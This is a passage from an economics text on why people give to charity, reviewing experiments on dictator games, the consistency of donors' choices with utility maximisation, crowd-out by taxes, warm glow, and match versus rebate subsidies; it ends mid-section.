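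In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied Salvation Army collectors outside a supermarket near Boston over four days before Christmas. Collectors stood at one or both of the main doors. They rang a bell and either said nothing or tried to make eye contact and said "Please give today". With a collector at one door, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55 per cent and the money collected by 69 per cent. It also led about a third of the people who would have used that door to avoid it. Hardly anyone avoided the silent collector.

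Many of the avoiders used a side door. The researchers had not realised that it led into the shop, so they had to infer its traffic from the drop in shoppers at the main doors. They returned in 2013 to count customers with no collectors present, and found nothing in the usual pattern of traffic that would explain the drop. In a later experiment in Alaska, Trachtman and others again found that shoppers avoided a collector, though fewer did. Avoidance disappeared when the temperature fell to 0°F (−18°C), presumably because the detour had become too unpleasant.

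Andreoni and colleagues think that being asked arouses empathy, and that people avoid the request to keep themselves from giving more than they had planned. They doubt that shoppers were protecting their image, since a donor can look just as generous in front of a collector who rings a bell without speaking. But ignoring someone who has spoken to you looks ruder than walking past a bell, so their experiment does not rule out concern for appearances. They accept that it does not rule out the discomfort of refusing either.

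### Three motives and self-interest

Concern for others is the only one of the three motives that directly contradicts self-interest. Anyone who gives up money because they want the recipient to be better off is not purely self-interested. That motive fits the people who looked up the child's payoff and then gave, the donors who still made larger gifts when there was a tick-box, and Ruth, whom nobody asks for money. But they could all be giving for the pleasure of it, a motive known as warm glow. Researchers need a different kind of test to separate warm glow from concern for the recipient.

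A donor who gives to look generous gets something for herself in return. A public gift may even be consistent with payoff maximisation if it wins her customers or friends. An anonymous game played once offers no such reward. In Larson and Capra's double-blind version, nobody else could link participants to their choices, but participants may still have avoided learning how their choices affected the other player so that they could keep thinking well of themselves. Giving money away to protect that self-image is self-interested, but it does not maximise the giver's payoff.

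People who give because refusing is unpleasant can also be entirely self-interested, but they are not maximising their payoff. The clearest case comes from some dictator games in which, according to Andreoni and colleagues, many people paid part of their money to leave. Someone who pays $1 to leave a $10 game ends up with $9, when they could have stayed, given nothing and kept $10. A payoff maximiser would never do this, and neither would someone whose aim was to help the other player, who then gets nothing.

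The discomfort of refusing may itself depend on caring about others. In Chicago, the estimated discomfort was more than twice as great for the children's hospital as for the research centre, which fewer people wanted to support. People may feel guiltier about refusing a cause they value, or they may only expect the fundraiser to think worse of them.

Payoff maximisation is therefore false as a general account of behaviour, whichever motive matters most. Harrison and Binmore's appeal to high stakes and practice somewhat weakens the evidence from games played once for $5. It does little to explain charity, because people give year after year and have had plenty of time to learn that giving leaves them poorer. The evidence against self-interest is strong but less conclusive than the evidence against payoff maximisation, because much giving that looks generous depends on who is watching and whether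 the donor can opt out.

### Why utility maximisation survives

None of these motives contradicts utility maximisation, because a utility function can include any of them. Ann's includes her concern for the hospital and her dread of being asked for money at her door. List notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not specify whether a person cares about other people's income. Game theorists added the assumption that players care only about their own. Economists have since proposed utility functions that include a dislike of unequal outcomes.

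The effect of letting dictators take money is harder to reconcile with utility maximisation, because this option changed how many people gave without changing either player's payoff from a gift of $1. Preferences over payoffs alone cannot explain that. A defender of the theory has to add that giving nothing feels different when taking is possible. They could test this claim by predicting how dictators will behave when they can take $2.

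Another, simpler reason these experiments cannot refute utility maximisation is that a single choice by each person cannot contradict it. List's dictators each played only one version of the game, and the Chicago households each received a single visit. To find out whether a donor acts on a stable ranking of the options, researchers have to watch the same person give several times while the cost of giving changes.

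## Do donors' choices fit a utility function?

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 students play a dictator game in which the price of giving varied. Each student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous classmate, and a token's value depended on who got it. In one question, she had 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two if she passed it. Other questions changed the number of tokens or their values, so she gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the classmate received. Each point paid 10 cents. Most students answered eight questions, and a final group of 34 answered 11. The researchers picked one answer at random and paid it out, so any question could determine the payment.

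On average, students passed fewer tokens when giving cost more. Out of 60 tokens, they passed about 19 when a token was worth twice as much to the classmate as to the giver, 15 when it was worth the same to both, and 13 when it was worth half as much to the classmate.

A student has many chances to contradict herself in these questions. Suppose that when a token is worth two points to her and one to the classmate, she passes 50 of her 60 tokens, so she gets $2 and the classmate gets $5. When the values are reversed, she passes only 10, so she gets $5 and the classmate gets $2. Each time, she could have chosen the other outcome and had 15 tokens left over, so she violates GARP as the first shopper did with tea and coffee.

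Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and for 14 of them a tiny change to their choices would have removed every violation. Three had a CCEI below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. Andreoni and Miller concluded that over 98 per cent of the students had made choices consistent with utility maximisation.

They also simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78 per cent violated GARP when they faced the eight questions and 95 per cent when they faced the 11. At those rates, about 143 of the 176 students would have violated GARP. The figure of 98 per cent makes the students look a little too consistent beside these rates, because it ignores their small violations while the simulation counts every violation. When every violation is counted, 10 per cent of students violated GARP, still far below the 78 to 95 per cent of random choosers.

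### Different kinds of giver

Many students followed a simple rule exactly. Forty (23 per cent) always kept everything, 25 (14 per cent) always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 (6 per cent) always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. If *s* is the student's own payoff and *o* the other person's, these three groups maximised *s*, the smaller of *s* and *o*, and the total *s* + *o* respectively.

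Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the remaining 100 students to the rule that came closest to their choices. They then estimated a utility function for each group:

*U* = [*a* · *s*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The weight on the student's own payoff is *a*, and *ρ* measures how willing she is to accept unequal payoffs for the sake of a larger total. When *ρ* is 1 and *a* is one half, she cares only about the total. As *ρ* falls toward minus infinity, she comes to care only about whoever gets less. The table shows the share of tokens that each kind of student would pass under the exact rules and under the estimated functions.

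| Kind of student | Number | Token worth twice as much to the classmate | Worth the same to both | Worth twice as much to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly selfish | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly selfish | 43 | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Exactly equal | 25 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Nearly equal | 28 or 29 | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| Exactly total-maximising | 11 | 100% | any share | 0% |
| Nearly total-maximising | 28 or 29 | 62% | 28% | 9% |

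A student who wants equal payoffs passes more tokens as giving becomes more expensive, while one who wants a large total passes fewer. Averaging across students would hide this difference. Asking each student a single question would also mislead, since someone who maximises the total appears very generous when giving is cheap and selfish when it is expensive.

The rules also help to explain the high rate of consistency. Anyone who follows one of them exactly satisfies GARP, so all 18 violators were among the 100 students who made more complicated trade-offs. Their violations were usually slight.

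A utility function that fits one set of choices is more useful if it also predicts others. Andreoni and Miller applied their functions to one of their earlier experiments, in which each person in a pair could cooperate or try to profit at the other's expense. The functions predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent would cooperate, and about 20 per cent did. The predictions were less accurate for experiments in which people contribute to a shared fund over several rounds, because by the last round people gave less than predicted.

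### Paying to bring someone else down

The usual test assumes that people prefer more to less, including more for the other person. Andreoni and Miller checked this with the final group of 34 students. They fixed how many tokens the student and a classmate each had, and let the student choose what a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. In one question the student had 10 tokens and the classmate had 130. At 10 cents a token, the student would get $1 and the classmate $13. At 5 cents, the student would get 50 cents and the classmate $6.50.

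Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 cents at least once, which reduced both payoffs. They did this 21 times in total, 15 of them in the two questions that gave the classmate more than the student. In the question with 10 and 130 tokens, the students who chose less than 10 cents chose about 5 cents on average, and one chose zero.

A utility function can allow for wanting less inequality at one's own expense. The researchers therefore looked for preferences that might rank some larger payoffs below smaller ones but were still convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is at least as good as either. The choices of four of the eight students fitted such preferences. Those of the other four, about one in eight of the whole group, did not. The group was small, but this failure rate is much higher than the 2 per cent in the main test.

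### Fifty choices each

Andreoni and Miller recruited from intermediate and advanced economics courses, whose students may be more used than most people to looking for the best option within a budget. With only eight or 11 questions, participants also had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, recruited 76 Berkeley undergraduates from all subjects and had each make 50 choices. Each time, a computer drew a new budget line, and the student clicked on a point that represented her own payoff and another student's.

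Only eight students' choices were perfectly consistent with GARP, and all eight had kept everything for themselves every time. Half of the students wasted money at least once by choosing a point below the line, where either person could have had more without the other having less. But 71 per cent had a CCEI above 0.90 and 54 per cent above 0.95. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, put the share above 0.95 at 67 per cent in the data from the published version of the study.

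These scores are much more impressive than they would be after eight questions. Among 25,000 simulated people who each made 50 random choices, the average CCEI was 0.60 and only 12 scored above 0.90. With just eight random budgets, the average was 0.91, so some of the near-perfect scores in the earlier experiment may be due to its small number of questions. Five of the Berkeley students scored below the average random chooser.

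In *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014) gave the same task to 1,002 American adults aged 19 to 91, through an online survey panel. The participants' average CCEI was 0.86. About 74 per cent scored above 0.80, compared with 10 per cent of random choosers. People without a college degree scored 2.6 percentage points lower than graduates. Graduates were also more likely to finish the experiment, so it probably overstates the general public's consistency a little.

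The adults differed from the students more in generosity than in consistency. Only 8 per cent of the adults kept nearly everything, while 37 per cent kept, on average, about half of the tokens. Most people's choices come close to fitting some utility function, as studies of students found, but those studies seem to overestimate how many people are selfish.

People's mistakes may also follow a pattern. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina gave 80 people aged 25 to 34 a dictator game with 41 budgets, and 65 of them violated GARP. They then worked out what prices would have made the inconsistent choices consistent with the rest. For most people, these prices were less extreme than the real ones. When keeping money was cheap, one person gave away far more than their other choices implied, and when it was expensive, they kept more than those choices implied. The researchers call this price insensitivity,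 and found it in the Berkeley data too. They accept that their choice of budgets partly shaped the pattern. If the pattern is real, some people seem generous only because they don't take enough account of what giving costs them.

### Letters from the opera

In laboratory experiments, the choices are simple and the experimenter provides the money. In *Testing consumer theory*, Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017) studied real donors. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to people who had bought tickets, asking them to support a project for disadvantaged children. Every letter mentioned an anonymous donor who would provide up to €60,000. In the basic version he had simply promised the money, and in the other four he would add to each gift according to a formula. The opera randomly assigned the 18,725 recipients to the five versions.

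| What the anonymous donor offered | Share who gave | Average gift | Average amount the project received per gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000, whatever others gave | 3.5% | €132 | €132 |
| 50 cents for each euro | 4.2% | €101 | €151 |
| €1 for each euro | 4.2% | €92 | €185 |
| €1 for each euro, if the gift was above €50 | 4.3% | €98 | €194 |
| €20 for any gift | 4.7% | €69 | €89 |

As the match rose from nothing to 100 per cent, the average gift fell from €132 to €92, but the project received more. Like the students who wanted equal payoffs, these donors responded to the better price partly by keeping more money for themselves. The fall is consistent with utility maximisation, but a rise would have been too, because the theory allows people to spend either more or less on something that becomes cheaper.

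The theory does make predictions when budgets cross. Suppose a woman would give €50 if the donor added a flat €20, so that the project received €70. If the donor instead added 50 cents for each euro, her €50 would bring in €75. Giving only €30, which would bring in €45, would then be inconsistent, because under the flat offer she could have given €30 and the project would have received €50, but she preferred to give €50. The two offers are equally good for a gift of €40, so the share of recipients who give more than €40 should be at least as high with the 50 per cent match as with the flat €20.

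Adena and colleagues made 14 comparisons of this kind, and 13 gave no reason to reject utility maximisation. The exception involved the offer to match gifts above €50. If donors' preferences are convex, someone who would give less than €50 under an unconditional match should give no more than €50 under this one. Instead, many gifts were slightly above €50. The researchers suggest that donors did not want to look cheap. A simpler explanation is that the letter promised to match gifts "above €50", so anyone who took it literally had to give more than €50 for the match.

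Passing 13 of 14 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the predictions require only that one share be at least as large as another, and the average gifts were far from the points where the budgets crossed. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes violations harder to detect. Averages can also hide individual inconsistency, because one donor's error may cancel out another's.

Each person received only one letter, so nobody could contradict themselves. The researchers chose this design because people's income or tastes might have changed between letters. To study individuals, they used a statistical model to predict what each donor would have given after a different letter, based on the donor's sex, ticket purchases and whether they lived in Munich, and compared this prediction with the actual gift. The predicted and actual gifts together violated GARP for 88 of 466 donors, which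 is the basis for the researchers' claim that at least 80 per cent behaved consistently.

The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the model's predictions and is not a direct observation of donors choosing consistently. Of the 48 people who gave less than €40 with the 50 per cent match, 46 counted as violators, because the model predicted that they would have given more than €40 with the flat €20. None of the 103 people who gave more than €40 with the flat €20 counted as violators. A model built on averages will seldom predict a very small gift, so it will count most people who made one as violators, but few who gave generously. The researchers' own explanation is that the flat €20 attracted people who would otherwise have given nothing, which makes the groups of donors hard to compare.

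About 96 per cent of recipients gave nothing. Someone who would ignore every version of the letter satisfies GARP perfectly, so the researchers sensibly left non-donors out of the 80 per cent figure. The result therefore describes at most 780 donors and is little evidence about the other 17,945 people.

### What consistency leaves open

A consistent preference isn't necessarily a wise one. A student who insists on equal payoffs, given 40 tokens worth three points each to her and one to a classmate, passes 30 tokens. Both people end up with $3, so she has given up $9 to provide $3. Another student could keep the whole $12. Both satisfy GARP, which doesn't test whether either of them chose well. Similarly, an opera donor's consistency wouldn't show that the project helped the children.

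Consistency also does not show that someone weighed up the options. Five of the Berkeley students spent roughly the same share of every budget on the other person, whatever the price. They may have been following a habit.

A person's preferences may be consistent within one setting but change in another. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 per cent when each dollar given cost them a dollar, compared with 9 and 15 per cent in two double-blind experiments. Andreoni and Miller allow for this by letting the utility function depend on features of the game, such as anonymity, but they held those features fixed in their experiment, so they could not measure how preferences change with them.

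Preferences seem fairly stable over time when the task stays the same. Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, found that people's preferences in 2013 were a good guide to those three years later, although people whose household income had risen became more self-interested. Stability across different tasks is harder to establish. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-based altruism*, argue that one kind of utility function can explain why people give when asked, prefer not to be asked, and take money when they can. They drop convexity and let people judge payoffs against a reference point, and they support the argument with the choices of 981 people in 83 versions of the dictator game.

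Finally, a good fit does not show that the donor cares about the recipient's welfare. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment the recipient always started with nothing, so the size of the gift determined the recipient's payoff, and a student would have made the same choices whether they cared about the gift or the payoff. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, separated the two by giving the recipient some money in advance in 12 of 18 questions. Anyone who cares only about what each person ends up with should take that money into account when deciding how much to pass. A utility function based only on final payoffs fit the choices of 40 per cent of the 119 dictators. When Korenok and colleagues allowed people to value the amount passed as well, 66 per cent fit. Adding a variable can never reduce the number of people who fit, but this test was still hard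 to pass, since 95 per cent of simulated random choosers failed it.

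## Altruism and warm glow

Korenok and colleagues could explain more dictators' choices once the utility function included the amount passed as well as each person's final payoff. Economists had argued about that addition since the 1980s, because it changes the model's prediction of what happens when the state starts paying for something that donors already support. A pure altruist cares only about what the charity achieves, so she does not mind whether the money comes from her gift or her taxes. A donor who also enjoys giving does mind, because paying a tax does not feel like making a gift.

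### How a pure altruist responds to a tax

Suppose a donor's utility is

*U* = (1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *G*,

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *G* is what the charity receives from everyone, and *a* is 0.6. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. She has $46, and other people give the charity $4.

She is in effect dividing $50 between herself and the charity, except that she cannot take the $4 others have already given. Another dollar for the charity raises her utility by *a*/*G* and lowers it by (1 − *a*)/*x* because she keeps less. The two effects are equal when the charity gets 60 per cent of the $50, or $30, and she keeps $20, so she gives $26.

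Now suppose the state taxes her $6 and passes it to the charity. She has $40 and the charity has $10 before she gives anything. She is still dividing $50 and still wants the charity to have $30, so she gives $20. Economists call this complete crowd-out, because her gift falls by the full amount of the tax and the charity is no better off.

Any donor whose utility depends only on *x* and *G*, whether or not the function is logarithmic, can reach the same combinations as before, provided the tax is no larger than the gift she would have made.

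Crowd-out is smaller if the extra money comes from someone else. If her income stays at $40 and others raise their gifts from $4 to $10, her own gift falls from $22.40 to $20, or by 40 cents for each extra dollar they give. She treats the extra money partly as a rise in her income and spends some of it on herself.

### Why pure altruists would rarely give

The same reasoning predicts very little giving when many people care about the same cause. Suppose six people have the utility function above, three with $60 each and three with $40 each. The richer three give $20 each, so the charity gets $60. Each of the poorer three, with $40 and seeing $60 already given, wants the charity to have 60 per cent of $100. It already has that amount, so they give nothing, although they care about the charity as much as the richer three do.

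In this example, people give only if their income is more than two thirds of the charity's total. As more people join, the total rises and so does the income at which giving starts. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the population grows. He concluded that the model had "little, if any, predictive power". But most Americans give, and Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, take this as a sign that donors care about more than what the charity achieves.

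A pure altruist would keep giving in a large population if other people's gifts did not make her own less valuable to her. Ruth, for example, may think that treating one more malaria patient matters just as much however many patients other donors have paid for. But she would still cut her gift by £1 for every £1 the state took from her and gave to the charity, so evidence of partial crowd-out counts against this version of pure altruism too.

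### Adding warm glow

Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, proposed that donors may be impure altruists, who give partly for the warm glow. In the example, this adds a term for the donor's own gift, *g*:

*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *G* + *β* ln *g*.

The weight on what the charity receives is *α*, and the weight on warm glow is *β*. The table compares the pure altruist above with an impure altruist for whom *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1. The state moves $6 from the donor to the charity between the first and second rows, and between the third and fourth.

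| Given by others | Donor's money | Pure altruist gives | Impure altruist gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $26.00 | $26.30 |
| $10 | $40 | $20.00 | $20.91 |
| $28 | $46 | $16.40 | $20.03 |
| $34 | $40 | $10.40 | $15.68 |

The pure altruist always cuts her gift by $6. The impure altruist cuts hers by $5.39 when others give little and by $4.35 when they give more, so crowd-out falls from 90 to 73 per cent. When the charity has little, she gives mainly because it needs the money, but as it receives more, another dollar does less good and giving for its own sake becomes a larger part of her motive.

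If others give millions, a donor with $40 can make almost no difference to the total, so only warm glow affects her choice. She then gives a fifth of her money, or $8. Each dollar of tax lowers her gift by only 20 cents, because it leaves her poorer. The model therefore allows for both widespread giving to large charities and partial crowd-out.

### The first experiments

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) had 108 students play a game in groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, each student decided how many of seven tokens to put into a shared fund. A table showed the payoff for each combination of choices, and the payoffs gave students who cared only about money the same incentives as pure altruists. Students who cared only about money should each have put in three tokens and earned 61 cents, although they would have earned $1.09 each if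 everyone had put in six. In a taxed version, two of each student's tokens went into the fund automatically, so these students should have added only one more.

Untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed students added 1.35 to the compulsory two. The two-token tax therefore reduced voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens, a crowd-out of 71.5 per cent. In the last round that each group played together, crowd-out was 84 per cent. Andreoni also changed the size and layout of the table and found that this did not explain the result.

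He accepted that the experiment gave no direct evidence about motives. The tax guaranteed that the other two players would contribute something, so students may have contributed more because they were less afraid of being exploited. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, also pointed out that students who cared about each other's earnings could all reasonably have settled on three, four or five tokens, with or without the tax. Even pure altruists might therefore have shown no crowd-out.

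Bolton and Katok removed the other players' influence by using a dictator game. In one version the dictator started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other with $15 and $5. A pure altruist who gave at least $3 in the first version should have given $3 less in the second, and one who gave less than $3 in the first should have given nothing in the second. They calculated that crowd-out was 73.7 per cent. Many dictators split the money equally, giving $8 in the first version and $5 in the second, as pure altruists would, so the partial crowd-out came from the rest.

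The evidence that crowd-out was incomplete is weak. It reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045, in a one-sided test) only after Bolton and Katok added a third group of dictators. The estimated amount of crowd-out also depends on the method. Korenok and colleagues note that the average gift fell by 86 cents, or 29 per cent of the $3. Bolton and Katok's figure of 74 per cent is higher because it allows for people who gave less than $3 in the first place and so could not cut their gifts by $3. Their method seems a fairer test of pure altruism, but the gap between the two figures shows that the 74 per cent means little without an explanation of how it was calculated.

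Other laboratory results range from no crowd-out to complete crowd-out. In an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, the result switched from one extreme to the other depending on how the researchers described the tax.

### Books for children after house fires

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, pointed out that all these experiments measured crowd-out at only one level of outside giving, although impure altruism implies that it varies with that level. Crowd-out of 80 per cent when a donor has $40 and others give $10 fits a donor with weights of 0.40 on altruism and 0.10 on warm glow. It also fits donors with weights of 0.27 and 0.01, or 0.35 and 0.35, and a donor who cares only about warm glow. Researchers can therefore reject pure altruism from a single measurement, but they cannot tell what motivates the donor instead.

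The researchers worked with the American Red Cross in south-western Pennsylvania, which gave families emergency help after house fires but had nothing for the children. They matched each of 85 students with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had suffered severe fire damage. The student could give money to buy the child books, and a foundation would add a fixed amount. Nobody else was giving the child books, so the student decided the total, as the theory assumes.

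Each student made six decisions, one of which the researchers carried out. In four of them, the student had $40 to divide and the foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34. In the other two, the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4 or $28. The table above shows four of the six decisions. The experiment was double-blind, and one student in each session watched the procedures and helped to post the cheques.

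Students gave $20.82 on average. One never gave anything, and five always gave everything. In all, students gave nothing or everything in one decision in eight. They could not go below or above those limits, and ignoring this would exaggerate the evidence against pure altruism, so the researchers adjusted for it.

| | Foundation gives $4, then $10 | Foundation gives $28, then $34 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-out, adjusted | 97% | 82% |
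| Crowd-out, unadjusted | 94% | 77% |
| *p*-value for complete crowd-out, adjusted | 0.39 | 0.034 |

The researchers could reject pure altruism among the students at the high level but not at the low level. If they had tested only one level, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose.

The main test was whether crowd-out fell. When the researchers analysed all the decisions together, they estimated a fall of 18 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.07. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though the test was one-sided, so only a fall could count as evidence for the theory. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value about twice as large.

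The evidence is stronger in cases where the foundation gave more and the student was not taxed. In these cases, each extra dollar from the foundation reduced the student's gift by 64 cents at the low level and by 42 cents at the high level (*p* = 0.013 for the difference). Pure altruists would not have responded differently at the two levels, because the students shared extra income with the child at about the same rate at both.

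### How much of each motive

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated the weights in the utility function. For the group as a whole, the weight on altruism was 0.594 and the weight on warm glow was 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3 per cent of the combined weight on giving. They also estimated the weights for each student.

| Motive | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism only | 37 | 43.5% |
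| Altruism and warm glow | 33 | 38.8% |
| Warm glow only | 8 | 9% |
| Could not be estimated | 7 | 8% |

At least 70 of the 85 students thus cared about what the child received. This bears on the claim that people seek only their own gain, because a donor who wanted only a pleasant feeling would have ignored the size of the foundation's gift.

The exact weights are less certain, because they depend on the shape of the utility function. With the group's weights, the function implies that a student would pass on about 60 cents of an extra dollar, but students passed on between 32 and 41 cents, depending on the method. The function also implies that crowd-out would fall only from about 98 to 90 per cent. It therefore describes the average gift better than how students responded to changes. The researchers also warn that people may have different motives for giving to other causes, such as their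 old university.

### Crowd-out outside the laboratory

Studies of real charities find much less crowd-out. The estimates Andreoni collected ranged from 5 to 28 per cent, including about 13 per cent for public radio. In a later literature survey by Korenok and colleagues, most estimates fall between 0 and 30 per cent.

These figures do not measure donors' motives directly. A famine may increase both grants and gifts, which hides any crowd-out. When Abigail Payne corrected for this kind of problem in 1998, she found crowd-out of about 50 per cent. Charities may also do less fundraising once they have a grant, which reduces gifts even if donors have not reacted to the grant. These problems bias the estimates in opposite directions, so the true size of donors' response is uncertain.

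The warm-glow model gives one reason why laboratory and field results differ. The children in Pennsylvania received a few dollars' worth of books from other sources, while a national charity receives millions of dollars. With the group's weights, a student with $40 would give such a charity only about $2, and crowd-out would be about 5 per cent. A small weight on warm glow can therefore account for nearly all giving to a large charity.

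The estimates for individual students fit giving in the outside world less well. The 37 pure altruists should give nothing to any large charity, yet most households give. Six decisions may be too few to detect a slight taste for giving. The students may also have thought about a particular child in a way that few people think about a charity's total income.

### Is warm glow an ad hoc repair?

Andreoni added warm glow after the simpler theory had failed, so critics can object that the new term merely relabels the failure. Hodgson's complaint that a defender can always add an unseen benefit seems to apply exactly. The name also implies that economists know more about donors' feelings than they do. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy alongside the desire for a warm glow, and the same term can represent all of them.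 A man who gives away a tenth of his income to avoid guilt behaves much like one who gives it because he enjoys giving.

Supporters concede part of the objection. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues say that without some restrictions on preferences, the model is "void of testable predictions" beyond partial crowd-out, which economists already knew about when Andreoni proposed it. To predict a steady fall in crowd-out, they had to assume that a donor's utility is the sum of separate utilities from the gift, the charity's total and the donor's own spending. If crowd-out had stayed the same, a defender of the model could have blamed that assumption.

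The reply is that the model later predicted something nobody had looked for. Andreoni proposed the model in 1989, and in 2002 Ribar and Wilhelm showed that it implied weaker altruistic motives at the margin as others gave more. The Pennsylvania experiment then tested whether crowd-out fell as others' giving rose, and the result could have contradicted the model. Some philosophers of science think that a theory gains more support from such a prediction than from explaining facts already known. The reply is sound in principle, but the support comes from an experiment with 85 students and a *p*-value of 0.07 on the main test.

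Korenok and colleagues added to the case by using the utility functions they had estimated for their own dictators to forecast Bolton and Katok's results. They predicted that the average gift would fall by $1.17. It fell by 86 cents, whereas complete crowd-out would have meant a fall of up to $3. They also came close to predicting List's finding that recipients did worse when dictators could take money. This required treating a dictator who could take $1 and did not as having given $1, which is debatable because that dictator did nothing.

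Crumpler and Grossman isolated warm glow by fixing the total that a charity would receive. The experimenter reduced its own donation by whatever a participant gave. A pure altruist would keep everything, but participants gave away about 20 per cent of their money.

In *The Price of Warm Glow*, Lilley and Slonim (2013) studied people who could give a charity both money and time. Suppose a woman can earn $20 an hour, and an hour of her help is worth $10 to the charity. If she worked the hour and donated $10 instead of volunteering, the charity would gain just as much and she would keep the other $10. A pure altruist would never volunteer in this case, but someone who gets a separate warm glow from volunteering might. The researchers promised some participants a certificate showing how much the charity had gained, and others a certificate showing how much time and money they had given. As the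 model predicted, the first group showed more crowd-out and wasted less. The second group gave more in total.

Warm glow may also affect which choices people want to have. Evren and Minardi (2011) derive it from people's preference for being free to act selfishly, even if they don't intend to. Suppose Ruth's employer offered either to deduct £20 a month for the charity or to let her decide each month. If she gives partly for warm glow, she should prefer to decide, even if she would give £20 every time. A pure altruist who planned to give £20 would not care. The shoppers who used a side door to avoid the Salvation Army collector gave up the chance to choose, so discomfort probably explains their giving better than warm glow does.

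## Donors' response to framing, scale and effectiveness

Economists and psychologists criticise donors on two grounds, and only the first, inconsistency, counts directly against utility maximisation. Suppose Ruth would support a clinic if its leaflet said that nine in ten patients recover, but not if it said that one in ten does not. Both leaflets describe the same outcome. A utility function gives each outcome one number however anyone describes it, so it cannot fit both decisions.

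The other criticism is that donors do less good than they could. Suppose Ruth's £20 would treat four patients through one charity and two through another, and she always chooses the second because she knows its founder. Her choices satisfy every axiom. They are a mistake only if she wants to treat as many patients as possible, and her monthly gifts to the same charity are some evidence that she also wants something else.

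### Matches and rebates

Researchers have tested whether donors are consistent by offering them the same price of giving in two forms. With a match, a third party adds to the gift, as the anonymous donor did for the Bavarian State Opera's project. With a rebate, the donor gets part of the gift back, as many taxpayers do. The table shows how a donor can spend $50 of her own money under each.

| Offer | She gives | She gets back | Gift costs her | Charity receives |
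|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 match | $50 | nothing | $50 | $100 |
| 50% rebate | $100 | $50 | $50 | $100 |

With either a 1:1 match or a 50 per cent rebate, it costs a donor 50 cents to provide the charity with a dollar. In general, the price of providing a dollar is 1/(1 + *m*) when the match adds *m* dollars to each dollar given, and 1 − *r* when the rebate returns a share *r*, so the prices are equal when *m* = *r*/(1 − *r*). A donor who cares only about what she keeps and what the charity receives should therefore hand over twice as much under the 50 per cent rebate as under the 1:1 match.

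Eckel and Grossman (2003), in *Rebates Versus Matching*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Texas at Arlington. Each student picked one of ten charities and made 12 decisions about how to divide money between herself and the charity. Some decisions came with a match, some with a rebate and some with neither, and a roll of a 12-sided die determined which decision counted. The table shows the average choices of students who had $7.50 to divide.

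| Price of giving $1 | Offer | Share of the money passed | Charity received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | Rebate | 52% | $3.92 |
| 50 cents | Match | 51% | $7.71 |
| 75 cents | Rebate | 52% | $3.89 |
| 75 cents | Match | 47% | $4.71 |

The students gave about half of their money whatever the offer, so when it cost them 50 cents to get a dollar to the charity, the charity received almost twice as much from the match as from the equivalent rebate.

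Eckel and Grossman compared 840 pairs of decisions, and the charity received more under the match in 604 and more under the rebate in only 142. Choosing two different points on the same budget line does not in itself violate GARP, because the student may be indifferent between them, but an indifferent student has no reason to favour the match.

Eckel and Grossman suggest that a match makes giving feel like a joint effort, whereas a rebate feels like a reward for something the donor did alone. In a later survey, other researchers asked people to compare a donor who gave under a match with one who gave under a rebate. Of those who answered, 42 per cent thought the matched donor was more generous and fewer than 8 per cent thought the rebate donor was. Eckel and Grossman also suggest that people focus on how two offers differ and ignore what the offers share, which in this case was the price.

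### Misread offers and smaller budgets

A simpler explanation for the gap between match and rebate is that the students misread the offers. Eckel and Grossman gave their instructions to 41 other students and asked each to work out the payoffs in six cases. Twenty-six got all six right, and the researchers thought most of the mistakes would have narrowed the gap. Yet when Davis, Millner and Reilly (2005) gave participants tables of the final payoffs, the gap shrank, though it did not disappear.

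Higgs and Uler (2025), in *Do Matches Really Outperform Rebates?*, noticed a different problem, that a rebate does not let donors give as much as a match does. With $7.50 and a 1:1 match, the average student in Arlington kept about $3.65 and the charity received $7.71. To give the charity that much with a rebate, she would have had to hand over $7.71 up front, which was more than she had.

They removed this cap by building the subsidy into a tax. In their illustration, a student who would otherwise have had $10 receives $20 and faces a 50 per cent tax. In the match version, she pays $10 in tax and can give up to $10, which the experimenter doubles. In the rebate version, gifts are exempt from the tax, so she can give up to $20. Either way, she can keep $10 while the charity receives nothing, keep nothing while the charity receives $20, or choose a split in between.

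Higgs and Uler ran the usual experiment with 147 students at the University of Maryland and the tax version with 151. They measured the response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in what the charity receives when the price of giving rises by 1 per cent.

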